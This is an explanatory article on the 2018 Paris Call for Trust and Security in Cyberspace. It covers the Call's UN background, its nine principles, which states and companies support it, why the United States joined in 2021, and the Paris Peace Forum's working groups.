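# The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace and the Paris Peace Forum's part in running it

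## What is the Paris Call, and what do its nine principles say?

The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace is a short, non-binding declaration on conduct in cyberspace. French President Emmanuel Macron launched it on 12 November 2018. States, public authorities, companies and civil society groups can all endorse it, and about 1,200 have. It consists of a preamble and nine principles, which cover subjects including attacks on critical infrastructure, election interference and software security. The French foreign ministry published the text. The Paris Peace Forum, a non-profit association that held its first annual conference in Paris that same week, has since helped run the initiative.

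### The UN norms before 2018

Cyber norms are shared expectations about acceptable conduct in cyberspace, and they have no legal force of their own. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) describes them as standards by which states can assess one another's activities and intentions. It adds that norms do not prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows.

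That report came from the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a series of small state-only groups, the first of which met in 2004. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, dates the substantive work on norms to 2010, when the second group noted that states had no shared understanding of them and recommended further talks. In 2013 the experts agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies in cyberspace. In 2015 experts from 20 states, including China, France, Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary norms, all addressed to states. Under these norms, a state should not, for example, damage critical infrastructure in breach of its obligations under international law, or harm another state's computer emergency response teams. It should also encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly. The General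 Assembly welcomed the report without a vote and called on member states to be guided by it.

The next group broke up in June 2017 without agreeing on a substantive report. ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* traces the failure to paragraph 34 of the draft, which dealt with self-defence, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps a state may take in response to another state's unlawful act). According to Géry, Douzet and Delerue (2020), in *The geopolitical representations of international law in the international negotiations*, China, Cuba and Russia refused to let the report mention that these bodies of law apply. The Cuban and Russian experts argued that such a passage could serve to justify the militarisation of cyberspace. Markoff (2017), the American expert and so a party to the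 dispute, concluded in *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* that governments unwilling to affirm these rules believed themselves free to act without limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review* recorded two competing explanations. One was that the experts had settled about 95 percent of the report before Cuba held out at the last moment, and the other was that the collapse was inevitable.

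France wanted to restart and lead the talks, and it also had a reason to involve companies. In *Regulations for private actors in cyberspace?*, Escudié (2019), writing as a French foreign ministry official, recalls that the 2017 experts had already agreed on a principle of responsibility for private firms when disagreement on the other point blocked their report. French diplomats continued to work on that principle. Foreign minister Jean-Yves Le Drian chaired a meeting on it alongside the General Assembly in September 2017, and this work led to the Paris Call a year later. Escudié argues that firms should be involved because they built cyberspace and most attacks exploit flaws in their products. He notes that large technology companies had criticised governments' hacking but had said nothing about their own responsibilities.

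Microsoft launched the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a set of industry pledges to protect customers, in April 2018, and Siemens promoted a Charter of Trust the same year. Citing the newspaper Le Monde, Laudrain (2018) reports in *Avoiding A World War Web* that Microsoft first asked the French government to back the Accord, but that French officials found it too narrow and too centred on industry. This account gives Microsoft a larger role in starting the Call than Escudié's does, though both can be true. Access Now, a civil society organisation for online human rights, also helped to draft the Call, as Fortune (2018) reported on the day of the launch.

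### The launch

Macron (2018), in *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, presented the Call while opening the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on Internet policy, at the headquarters of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. The Paris Peace Forum instead places the launch at its own conference, while the Paris Call's *For trust and security in cyberspace* (2021) names both events. The official text gives only the city and the date, "Paris, 12th of November, 2018".

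The confusion arises because the Call was presented at both events. According to the French Embassy in China's *Cybersecurity* (2018), Le Drian set out its aims at the first Paris Peace Forum, in the Grande Halle de la Villette, and Macron officially launched it later that day at the Internet Governance Forum, held at UNESCO. Macron told the audience that the Call had been "issued during" both events.

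In the same speech, Macron made the political case for the Call. He said that neither a "Californian" Internet dominated by private companies nor a "Chinese" one controlled by the state was satisfactory, and proposed that governments, companies and civil society work out rules together.

### The preamble

The French Foreign Ministry's English text begins by describing cyberspace as the shared responsibility of many actors "in their respective roles". Digital Watch's *Macron launches Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* links that phrase to the Tunis Agenda, the outcome of a UN summit on the information society. With this wording, companies and governments can endorse the same document without implying that they have the same powers or duties.

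Supporters then reaffirm that international law applies to states' use of information and communication technologies (ICT), including the UN Charter "in its entirety", international humanitarian law and customary international law. This list was pointed because it covers all three subjects that had divided the experts in 2017. It names humanitarian law directly. It covers the other two, self-defence and countermeasures, without using those words, since the Charter contains the right of self-defence and countermeasures belong to customary law. Supporters also reaffirm that people have the same rights online as offline, and they describe international law, together with the UN's voluntary norms, as the foundation of peace and security in cyberspace.

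The condemnation that follows is narrower because it covers only malicious cyber activities "in peacetime", notably those that do significant, indiscriminate or systemic harm to individuals and critical infrastructure. That leaves wartime cyber operations to humanitarian law. Supporters do, however, welcome impartial help for victims both during and outside armed conflict.

The preamble describes the Budapest Convention as "a key tool" against cybercrime. Parties to this 2001 Council of Europe treaty agree to criminalise offences such as illegal access to computers and to help one another investigate them. Endorsing the Paris Call does not make a state a party to the Convention, and companies cannot join it. The rest of the preamble recognises the responsibilities of major private companies and encourages coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities, in which a researcher who finds a flaw reports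 it so that the maker can fix it.

### What "non-binding" means here

A single sentence introduces the nine principles. In it, supporters "affirm our willingness to work together", through existing organisations and processes, to assist one another and take cooperative measures, "notably in order to" achieve nine things. The principles are therefore worded as purposes of cooperation. The French Foreign Ministry's French version is somewhat firmer, because in it supporters declare themselves "résolus à agir de concert" (resolved to act together), but neither version names an act that any particular supporter has to perform.

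The Paris Call creates no legal obligation, and the Government of Canada's *Frequently asked questions* (2020) describes it as a "nonbinding declaration". The 11 UN norms are also non-binding, but they are more specific. An observer who knew the facts could say whether a state had attacked another state's emergency response team, and so whether it had kept to the norm. The Paris Call's political promise is loose, because it is much harder to say whether a supporter has been willing to work together.

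### The nine principles

Under Principle 1, supporters are to work to prevent, and recover from, attacks on people and critical infrastructure that do, or could do, "significant, indiscriminate or systemic harm". Its closest forerunners are two of the 2015 norms, reproduced in UNIDIR's *GGE recommendations on international law and norms of responsible State behavior* (2019), under which states should not damage critical infrastructure and should protect their own. The principle includes only the protective half, so a hospital or a power company can also endorse it, but a government that endorses it makes no promise in this principle about its own attacks. The text does not define critical infrastructure. The Paris Call's *Advancing International Cyber Norms* (2021), a report from one of its later working groups, noted that there was still no universal agreement on what the term covers.

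Principle 2 protects the public core of the Internet, meaning the shared systems on which the whole network depends. The idea of protecting the Internet's core functions has a longer history, as the Paris Call working group report notes, but the wording came from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international panel of former officials, technologists and scholars. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Call to Protect the Public Core of the Internet* (2017) contains a norm for governments and private actors alike: they should not do, or knowingly allow, anything that "intentionally and substantially damages the general availability or integrity" of the core. To decide what belonged to the core, the Commission surveyed experts, who scored types of infrastructure from zero to ten. Every category scored above six. The Global Commission on the Stability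 of Cyberspace's *Definition of the Public Core, to Which the Norm Applies* (2018) accordingly takes in four groups:

- the routing and forwarding of data
- naming and numbering systems, such as the domain name system that turns web addresses into numerical ones
- the cryptographic mechanisms that establish security and identity
- physical transmission media, including undersea cables

The Paris Call repeats the Commission's description of the damage word for word but changes the verb. Supporters agree to work together to "prevent" such activity, whereas the Commission had asked actors not to conduct it. This is a large difference, because the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (2022) later described its norm as "primarily a norm of restraint", aimed largely at states. The Call also does not define the public core, so supporters have not endorsed the Commission's list.

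Principle 3 is to strengthen supporters' capacity to prevent foreign actors from undermining elections "through malicious cyber activities". This covers breaking into a voter register or stealing a campaign's emails. A foreign propaganda campaign that involves no hacking is at best a doubtful case, and interference by a domestic actor falls outside the principle. Canada's summary of the Paris Call includes an aim to "counter disinformation", but the word does not appear in the official text. An earlier model again came from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace. According to HCSS, the research institute that provided its secretariat, the commission called in May 2018 for a ban on cyberattacks against the technical infrastructure of elections. Under the commission's norm, actors "must not pursue, support or allow" such attacks. Principle 3 covers more of the electoral process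 than its technical infrastructure, but supporters promise only to build up their capacity.

Principle 4 concerns the theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, by means of ICT with the intent of giving companies or a commercial sector a competitive advantage. The 2021 working group report traces this language to the communiqué of the 2015 G20 summit at Antalya, and notes that the G20 leaders were speaking about states, while the principle is broader. The principle applies if an intelligence service steals a jet engine design to pass to a manufacturer at home, but not if it steals the same design to assess a rival's air force. It does not cover political or military espionage, and no other part of the Call mentions them.

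Principles 5 and 6 together correspond to a single 2015 norm, in which the experts asked states to protect the integrity of the supply chain and to seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools. Under Principle 5, which covers the second request, supporters are to "develop ways" of stopping the spread of tools and practices "intended to cause harm". The wording is cautious, partly because, as Escudié explains, it is hard to tell whether a given piece of software has a defensive or an offensive purpose. Governments had begun to restrict such tools in 2013, when they added "intrusion software" to the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods.

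Principle 6 is to make digital products and services more secure at every stage, from the supply of components to the end of a product's life. Of the nine principles, it applies most directly to companies. Escudié gives the example of the NotPetya attack of June 2017, which spread through a flaw in M.E.Doc, an accounting program. He wanted minimum security requirements for products, certificates that might become compulsory for critical components in sensitive sectors, and wide access to software fixes, even for customers without a maintenance contract. The principle includes none of these measures, and each supporter decides what level of security to provide.

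Principle 7 covers cyber hygiene, which means routine protective habits such as installing updates and using more than a password to log in. Supporters are to back efforts to strengthen "an advanced cyber hygiene for all actors", but the text does not define "advanced". The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Global Commission Introduces Six Critical Norms Towards Cyber Stability*, published days before the launch, includes a norm on "basic" cyber hygiene. After endorsing the Call, the Commission stated in *Global Commission Signs the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2018) that the text contained six of its norms, and listed five as examples, including hygiene. The shared wording on the public core shows that the Call drew on the Commission's norm, but the principles on hygiene and product security resemble the Commission's norms only in subject, and many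 other bodies were promoting the same things.

Principle 8 is to take steps to prevent non-state actors, including companies, from hacking back "for their own purposes or those of other non-State actors". A private victim of a cyberattack hacks back by breaking into the attacker's systems. The French version describes this as offensive cyber action in response to an attack. Escudié gives three reasons for opposing it: a company may blame the wrong party, damage bystanders' systems, or provoke the foreign state where the servers are located. In Digital Watch's *Hacking back*, an industry speaker explains that the principle arose because people were discussing whether to allow the practice in particular situations.

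The principle's wording closely follows French policy. France's 2018 cyberdefence strategy, in a passage Escudié quotes, opposes offensive operations that non-state actors conduct "for themselves or for the benefit of other" non-state actors. The strategy allows exceptions "in very precise cases", but the principle mentions none. The Global Commission's norm is wider, since the *Additional Note to the Norm Against Offensive Cyber Operations by Non-State Actors* (2018) applies it to any offensive operation by a non-state actor, whether or not the operation responds to an attack.

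The more important limit of principle 8 is its wording about purposes, which excludes contractors that hack on behalf of a government. The French embassy's summary mentions a clampdown on "online mercenary activities", but principle 8 covers mercenaries only when a private client hires them to strike back. The principle also does not cover what states do themselves. A French law of 2013 already allowed the state's own services to enter the computer systems behind an attack to neutralise its effects (Lawfare, 2018).

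Principle 9 is to promote the acceptance and implementation of international norms of responsible behaviour, along with confidence-building measures, which are practical steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding between states, such as a directory of officials to contact in an emergency. The principle connects the Call to the UN's work, and under it companies and civil society can help spread norms that states had drafted alone.

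### What the text leaves out

The Paris Call contains no duty to report, no body to monitor supporters, and no sanction for those who disregard it. Its only provision for follow-up is an agreement to meet again in 2019, at the Paris Peace Forum and at the Internet Governance Forum in Berlin. In his speech at UNESCO, Macron said that "the real challenge will be implementing it" and suggested that the Internet Governance Forum track the text's evolution, record its supporters and identify the measures needed to reach its goals. The declaration does not include this suggestion.

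None of the nine principles limits what states may do with their own offensive capabilities. A government that endorses the Call also reaffirms international law and the UN norms, which contain such limits, but it already had those commitments. Laudrain thinks state-led offensive operations were probably out of scope from the start, because France wanted support from governments with very different political outlooks. The drafting fits that reading, since an earlier text had asked states not to attack critical infrastructure or the public core, while the Paris Call asks everyone to help prevent such attacks.

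## Who supports the Paris Call, who does not, and why did the United States join in 2021?

### Growth since 2018

The number of supporters roughly tripled in a little over two years and has barely changed since. The Call launched with 370 supporters, including 51 governments, according to Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world*. They included all 28 countries then in the European Union and 27 of NATO's 29 members. MSSP Alert's *U.S. Fails to Sign Global Cybersecurity Pact* lists the other two NATO members, the United States and Turkey, among the governments that did not join.

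Early reports differ on how many companies joined. MeriTalk counted 224 companies and 92 non-profit groups, while Axios' *More than 50 nations, but not U.S., sign onto cybersecurity pact* (2018) gave 130 private sector groups and 90 charities and universities. Some large technology firms joined through two industry pacts, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord or the Charter of Trust, which may explain part of the difference.

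EU Reporter's *#Huawei joins #ParisCall for trust and security in #Cyberspace* gave a fuller breakdown of supporters when the Chinese equipment maker Huawei joined in 2019. The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* gave one for February 2021, and the Paris Call's official site had a later count in April 2025.

| Date | States | Public authorities | Civil society | Companies | Total |
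|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 51 | not given | 92 | 224 | about 370 |
| 2019, before Huawei joined | 67 | not given | 139 | 358 | 564 |
| February 2021 | 79 | 33 | 374 | 688 | 1,174 |
| April 2025 | 81 | 36 | 390 | 706 | 1,213 |

The total grew by about 800 in the first 27 months and by 39, or about 3 percent, in the next four years. Government sign-ups slowed earlier than company sign-ups, since the University of Texas (2019) already counted 75 states in December 2019. These are all net figures, so some supporters may have left.

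In August 2026 the Paris Peace Forum's *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* still gave a total of more than 1,200 supporters, including 80 states, more than 700 companies and more than 380 civil society groups. Those numbers look rounded, so the one-state difference from the official site's count is weak evidence that a government has left.

### How an organisation becomes a supporter

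Joining is easy. In 2018 the French Foreign Ministry published a web address for would-be supporters alongside the text of the declaration, and the official site invites states, local governments, companies and civil society organisations to join. The German Marshall Fund points out that supporters endorse the whole text and cannot choose among its principles.

The declaration sets no conditions for joining and has no procedure for removing supporters, and the invitation on the official site mentions neither. French officials may still check applicants, but neither text describes a check. The German Marshall Fund recognised that supporters might not always follow the principles, but thought enforcement was unlikely to be the answer because it would be technically and politically difficult. A place on the list therefore shows that an organisation was willing to endorse the text, but is little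 evidence of how secure its products are or how it behaves.

### Microsoft's part, and what companies gain

Microsoft had campaigned for cyber norms for several years before the launch, and published sets of proposals in 2015 and 2016, as War on the Rocks recounts. Some officials asked why the first set covered states but not industry, and critics of the second asked why Microsoft was making the case alone. The Tech Accord, with more than 30 companies, was partly a reply to both complaints. In February 2017 Microsoft had also called for a "Digital Geneva Convention". Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms* summarises it as a commitment by governments to avoid cyberattacks on the private sector and critical infrastructure, and to stop hacking to steal intellectual property.

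Microsoft had a direct interest in such rules because government hackers exploit flaws in its software. BuzzFeed reported that the company's president, Brad Smith, largely blamed the US National Security Agency for one damaging Windows exploit because the agency had built it and had not told Microsoft immediately. Smith then lobbied governments heavily for limits on cyberweapons.

According to several accounts, Microsoft helped draft the Paris Call. In an article reposted by Strategic Study India (2018), the company says it worked closely with the French government to craft the text. Cammozzo, in *Microsoft : « Aujourd’hui, la technologie est utilisée pour s’attaquer à la démocratie »*, circulated a French press report that the foreign ministry had negotiated the content directly with Microsoft. RUSI's *Why Haven’t India and Indonesia Signed Up For Anti-Spyware Dialogue?* says Microsoft and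 the French government brokered the Call together. None of these accounts identifies a passage that Microsoft wrote. The Call also fell well short of the commitments Microsoft had asked governments to make in 2017.

Microsoft's role in promoting the Call is easier to establish. In a speech in Paris on the day of the launch, Smith announced that more than 100,000 people in over 130 countries had signed Digital Peace Now, a petition that Microsoft ran with the campaign group Global Citizen. In September 2021 the same campaign began publicizing the Call under the hashtag #PickUpTheParisCall, according to Digital Peace Now's *The EU & U.S. Endorse The Paris Call*. The German Marshall Fund's 2021 study calls the Paris Call "the best available tool" for bringing different actors together on cyberspace governance, but Microsoft was the Fund's partner in that study.

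For other companies, the most visible benefit is publicity. The Paris Call's site illustrates each principle with supporters' projects, and some entries read much like advertising. The site lists the French firm Nameshield's domain name services under the principle on the public core of the Internet. YesWeHack, which runs programmes that pay people to report software flaws, appears under the principle on malicious tools as "Europe's Bug Bounty leader".

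Companies can also try to influence how others read the principles. Members of the Tech Accord supported the principle against hacking back but wanted clearer boundaries, so that it would not cover penetration testing, in which a client hires a security firm to attack the client's systems and find weaknesses. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief complained that corporate interests were "all over this initiative".

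Huawei and the Russian security company Kaspersky appear to have had a further reason to join, since both were distrusted abroad. At the launch, Axios noted accusations that Kaspersky had helped Russian hackers, and named Huawei among Chinese firms accused of benefiting from stolen intellectual property or assisting espionage. Kaspersky joined at once and said in its press release that it hoped the Call would improve security "in the face of growing mistrust" (Kaspersky Lab, 2018). The Call's site later featured the company's transparency programme, which includes moving data processing to Switzerland and letting outsiders review its source code. Neither company's home government supports the Call. A company endorses the text only for itself, so its support does not indicate a change of position in Moscow or Beijing.

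### The states that stayed out

At the launch, Axios named the United States, Australia, China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia as absentees. India was also missing from the German Marshall Fund's count in February 2021. China and Russia had still not joined that November, according to Nextgov's *US, EU Join French President’s Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2021).

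Support was also thin across much of Africa and Asia. About 30 of the first 50 or so states to support the Call were European. Hebrew University's *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2019) names only four supporters in Africa (Gabon, Morocco, the Republic of the Congo and Senegal) and five in Asia and the Middle East (Japan, Lebanon, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan). The French Foreign Ministry's launch-day list, *Liste des soutiens à l’Appel de Paris* (2018), adds Qatar.

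The German Marshall Fund still considered both continents underrepresented in 2021. It believed that most governments there were behind in accepting and implementing cyber norms, and that reaching them would take more resources. This can be only part of the explanation, because a government can accept the UN norms without seeing any need for a French declaration about them. According to the same study, the member states of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional organisation, agreed in 2018 to subscribe to the UN's 2015 norms, yet none of them is among the early supporters that Hebrew University names.

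Russia's objections are on record. Balakin (2019), in *In response to the statement on the Paris Call*, replied for Russia after French diplomats had presented the Call at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional security body. He agreed with its general aim of peace and security and then criticised four things:

- It imposed on the world the Budapest Convention, which in Russia's view violates state sovereignty.
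- Its multistakeholder approach gave states and non-state actors equal rights and so eroded the key role of states.
- Some provisions could imply that armed conflict between states in cyberspace was admissible.
- It asserted that existing international law applies to digital technologies, a view that Balakin called controversial and "not widely supported".

The third point repeats the argument that Russian and Cuban experts had made at the UN in 2017. The other points match the Call's text less well. Balakin quoted the Call as describing the Convention as the "most important" instrument, but the English preamble describes it only as "a key tool". The preamble also refers to actors "in their respective roles", which is hard to read as a claim to equal rights. The UN experts had already accepted in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace. Balakin did not say outright that these four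 points had kept Russia out, but they are the clearest explanation that any absent government has given.

China's reasons for not supporting the Paris Call can only be inferred, because no Chinese statement about it has come to light. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) takes the general position that cybersecurity is a question of every country's sovereignty, security and development. A more specific clue is that in 2017 China resisted any mention of humanitarian law, which the Call reaffirms.

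RUSI's analysts say India has long been reluctant to join agreements that it had no say in negotiating, and they cite the Budapest Convention and the Paris Call as examples. They infer this from a pattern and quote no Indian official on the Call. Indian organisations have been more willing to join, and the University of Washington's *Cybersecurity Profile 2025 India* (2025) reports that more than 60 are involved.

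Commentators often explained the absence of powerful states by saying that they did not want limits on their own hacking. MIT Technology Review's *France has launched a global cyber arms pact* wrote that China, Russia and the United States "presumably" did not want their hands tied. Axios' *U.S. hasn't signed cyber principles* (2018) made the same guess about Iran, Israel and North Korea, but noted that the United Kingdom, also a major cyber power, had joined. The guess is weakened by the fact that the principles do not restrict states' own offensive operations, though a government might still have worried that a loose declaration would lead to firmer rules later.

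### The American refusal in 2018

The State Department at first gave no reason. It told VICE News that the United States was "not in a position to endorse" the document, although it supported many of the policies in it (*The US joined with Russia, China and North Korea*). By 16 November a spokesperson had told Inside Cybersecurity that the department "had reservations with certain elements of the text itself" (*State Dept.: U.S. backs 'objectives' of Paris cyber document, efforts will continue*, 2018), but the department did not identify those elements. In a longer version of the reply, in the Washington Examiner's *‘Hot air’ from Paris won’t power the future of cybersecurity*, the spokesperson also described the administration's own cyber strategy as consistent with the Call.

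Former officials offered different explanations for why the United States had not joined. Nate Jones, formerly of the National Security Council, told VICE News that President Donald Trump and his adviser John Bolton distrusted multilateral efforts, particularly any that might limit what the United States could do in future. That year's cyber strategy had given intelligence agencies more room for offensive operations, which fits his account. Paul Triolo, another former official, thought the cause might simply be disorder, since the White House had lost its cybersecurity coordinator in May. He believed the government might yet join. Supporters of the Call told Axios that the United States had not ruled it out.

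Three years later, ZDNet's *VP Harris announces US support for international cybersecurity partnership in Paris* gave a different reason, reporting that the Trump administration had criticised the Call because China and Russia were absent from it. The State Department's published replies from 2018 do not contain that criticism, and the only documented objection is an unspecified one to the wording.

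Some experts thought the refusal hardly mattered. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the Paris Call "a lot of hot air" in the Washington Examiner. However, the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, backed the Call's goals.

### The decisions of November 2021

By 2021 the Biden administration was looking for foreign help against ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. In May, one such attack had shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier to the East Coast. Being outside the Call had also become awkward. In *US joins international cybersecurity partnership that Trump snubbed*, Lyngaas quotes Christopher Painter, a former American cyber diplomat, who said the country was "glaring by its absence" because China and Russia had not agreed to the Call either.

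On 8 November Menendez and Meeks (2021), the Democrats who chaired the Senate and House foreign affairs committees, wrote to Vice President Kamala Harris before her trip to the Paris Peace Forum. They asked how the administration would "engage with" efforts such as the Paris Call, and they welcomed her plans to work with allies and companies. They did not urge her to join the Call, although ZDNet reported that they did. The letter is unlikely to have caused the announcement, which came only two days later.

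Harris announced American support on 10 November after meeting Macron. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces Initiatives on Space and Cybersecurity* (2021) presents the decision as part of an American effort to re-engage with other countries on cyber issues, and calls the Paris Call "a voluntary commitment". The announcement also included a regular French-American dialogue on space.

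The State Department's statement the same day, *The United States Supports the Paris Call for Trust and Security* (Price, 2021), was more guarded. Price, the department's spokesperson, wrote that developing norms of responsible state behaviour was "uniquely the role and responsibility of states". He said that the United States interpreted the Call's "broadly framed language" in that light and consistently with its existing obligations, including those on privacy and freedom of expression. He added that supporting the Call did "not mark a change in U.S. Government policy". He also urged companies to take seriously their own commitment to make products more secure.

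The United States was endorsing the 2018 text, about which it had earlier had reservations. By setting out these qualifications in an interpretive statement, it could support the whole declaration while limiting what that support meant. Price and Balakin both insisted that states should make the rules for states, but Washington thought the Call could be read in a way that respected this, while Moscow objected to the multistakeholder approach itself.

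The official reason for joining, renewed international engagement, is credible but general. Axios' *U.S. joins global cybersecurity partnership ignored by Trump* placed the announcement in the context of a dispute with France, which had lost a $90 billion submarine contract when Australia turned to the United States and the United Kingdom. President Joe Biden had already tried to repair relations by calling the handling of the deal "clumsy". Supporting a declaration that Macron had launched was an easy way to keep repairing them, especially if it required no change of policy. The timing fits this explanation, but neither the White House nor Price mentioned the dispute.

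The European Union joined on 11 November. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced this at the Paris Peace Forum and welcomed the American decision to join (Hendrix, 2021, *US and EU join Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*). Every member state had supported the Call since 2018, so the EU's decision added no new country. Von der Leyen linked joining to product security, saying the aim was "to keep Trojan horses out of our Single Market".

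### The American position since January 2025

It is unclear whether the US government has confirmed or withdrawn its support since Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Call's official site still displayed its 2021 welcome to the United States in April 2025, and the Paris Peace Forum still described the country as a supporter in August 2026. Both statements come from the organisers and could be out of date. The United States endorsed guidelines from the Pall Mall Process in 2026, but that is a separate initiative on commercially sold hacking tools, so the endorsement does not show whether the country still supports the Paris Call.

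## Who runs the Paris Call, and what have its working groups and the Paris Peace Forum produced?

The French foreign ministry ran the Paris Call at first, though the 2018 declaration had not named anyone to do so. The ministry set up six working groups on different parts of the Call's agenda, and companies and research institutes chaired at least four of them. The Paris Peace Forum later became the Call's secretariat and started work of its own.

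### How the Forum took over from the ministry

The Paris Peace Forum works on international problems throughout the year, and its annual conference brings together governments, companies and civil society groups. It has no authority over the states and companies that support the Paris Call.

Foreign minister Jean-Yves Le Drian announced the six working groups at the Forum's third conference in November 2020, according to the Paris Call's *Building a Cyberstability Index*. The German Marshall Fund dates the announcement to 1 March 2021. The foreign ministry was probably publicising groups that were about to start, since at least two began work that month. The ministry also chose at least one chair. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry coalition, says in *The Third Anniversary of the Paris Call and Results from Working Group* that the ministry asked it to lead the work on UN negotiations.

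The German Marshall Fund thought the Call's biggest difficulty might be connecting so many different supporters. It proposed a "liaison hub" that would collect information on their projects and match them with donors, and might later assess whether supporters kept to the principles. The hub could be based in the foreign ministry, which already did some of this work, or at one or more non-governmental organisations.

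The Forum took on much of this role over the next two years, though the date of the handover is unclear. In June 2022 it brought supporters together in Lille to assess the Call's impact and discuss next steps (Paris Peace Forum, *Paris Call Meeting at the International Cybersecurity Forum*, 2022). In statements to UN delegates that July, it described its work within the Call but did not mention a secretariat (Paris Peace Forum, 2022). By 22 May 2023 Jérôme Barbier, who headed the Forum's digital work, was telling delegates that it "welcomes the secretariat" of the Call (Paris Peace Forum, 2023). The change probably came between July 2022 and May 2023, and it may have been gradual. Neither Barbier nor his colleagues said that the job included checking supporters' conduct.

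The French Foreign Ministry's *Guaranteeing Cybersecurity* (2026) still lists the Call among France's international initiatives, but it gives supporter figures from January 2020, so the ministry does not seem to be following the Call closely.

### The election compendium

Some supporters produced joint work before the six groups existed. Throughout 2020, the Canadian government, Microsoft and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund, held workshops on Principle 3, which concerns foreign interference in elections. They collected practices from officials, experts and companies, first in online summaries and then in *Multi-Stakeholder Insights: A Compendium on Countering Election Interference*, which they had planned for early 2021.

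According to a later summary by the Paris Call working group on norms, the compendium found that intelligence services and electoral authorities in many places have too little regular contact. It also found that disinformation around an election can be a sign of wider "hybrid" threats, which combine hacking with other forms of pressure. This goes beyond the wording of Principle 3.

The norms group reached many of the same conclusions in 2021 and put the compendium on its reading list. This suggests that the group used the compendium, but it doesn't show that the compendium reached new readers, because Microsoft helped lead both projects.

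### The six working groups of 2021

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2021) lists the tasks that the groups received.

| Group | Task | Chairs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enlarge the community of supporters | Unclear | No known report |
| 2 | Engage emerging countries | Unclear | No known report |
| 3 | Support UN negotiations with a multistakeholder approach | Cybersecurity Tech Accord | Study with seven recommendations |
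| 4 | Advance international norms | Microsoft, F-Secure, University of Florence | Recommendations on all nine principles |
| 5 | Build a stability index | CyberPeace Institute, GEODE, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies | Method for an index |
| 6 | Offer practical tools to supporters | Kaspersky and Cigref, with help from GEODE | Proposals on supply chain security |

There is little public record of what the two groups on recruitment did. The German Marshall Fund had suggested that the first group set a yearly target for new supporters. Whether or not it did, the total number of supporters barely grew in the following years. The United States and the European Union joined while the groups were at work, but there is no evidence that the groups influenced either decision. Support was weakest in Africa and Asia, which would have been an obvious concern for the group on emerging countries.

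**Participation at the UN.** More than 80 governments, companies and civil society groups took part in the Tech Accord's group. It first met at the end of March 2021 and then held sessions on how other fields involve non-state actors. At one, the Swiss organisation ICT4Peace was to present a code of conduct for private security companies as a possible model. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Paris Call* (2021) also invited written answers to six questions, including how the UN should accredit organisations and how governments should share information with them.

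The resulting study covers earlier UN practice, including disarmament talks, and examines why recent cyber negotiations had given non-state actors such a small role. The group wanted non-state actors to take part in a well-structured, regular and systematic way. Its seven recommendations include an inclusive accreditation process, timely sharing of information and closer cooperation on putting norms into practice. The group also hoped states would consider replacing temporary negotiations with a permanent UN body, an idea more than 50 states already supported.

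**All nine principles.** Microsoft, the Finnish security company F-Secure and the University of Florence held workshops on each principle and turned the discussions into a compendium. Much of the advice is general, and several chapters repeat that governments should work with companies, researchers and civil society. Some of the proposals are more specific:

- Someone should gather the leading norms into a single document, because companies that run critical infrastructure often do not know them.
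- Diplomats should speak of the "public core" of the Internet and avoid calling it critical infrastructure, since countries disagree about what that term covers.
- An index could rate the social responsibility of companies that sell cyber tools.
- Buyers need continuous assessments of a product's security, because a certificate describes it only at one moment.
- Organisations that handle reports of software flaws badly may eventually have to face sanctions, just as large fines made companies take European data protection law seriously.

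These proposals are not binding and, according to a note in the compendium, do not necessarily reflect the views of individual participants, the chairs or the ministry. The compendium was lightly edited, and its chapter on intellectual property still contains a reviewer's request that begins "Grateful if you could make the following tweak".

**The cyberstability index.** The CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss organisation that studies the harm cyberattacks do to people, worked with GEODE, a French research centre, and The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. Existing indices mostly rated individual states, for example on their cyber power or their preparedness for attacks. The three institutes wanted to measure the condition of cyberspace as a whole. They began with the definition of stability from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace and divided it into five components:

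- people's confidence that they can use cyberspace safely
- the availability and integrity of products and services
- the availability and integrity of information
- the management of change in relative peace
- the resolution of tensions without escalation

Each component was to have its own indicators. For instance, surveys of public trust and reports from companies' security officers could help measure confidence, and faults in the domain name system could help measure the availability of services. The institutes preferred indicators based on public data and established numbers, with as few subjective ratings of government policy as possible.

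The data for this hardly existed. Publishers of other indices often kept their raw data private, so nobody else could check it. Measuring confidence would probably mean collecting new data. Figures on malware infections were easier to find, but most did not show whether an infection had exposed data, altered it or disabled a service. The Commission's definition leaves out confidentiality, so an index based on it would need to separate these effects.

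The institutes therefore published a method in November 2021 and left others to collect the data and decide how to combine the indicators. They acknowledged that they had assumed a causal link between each indicator and stability. One intended use of the index was to find out whether the efforts of states and others were working, but even a finished index could show that attacks had become less disruptive without showing that the Paris Call, or any other agreement, was the reason.

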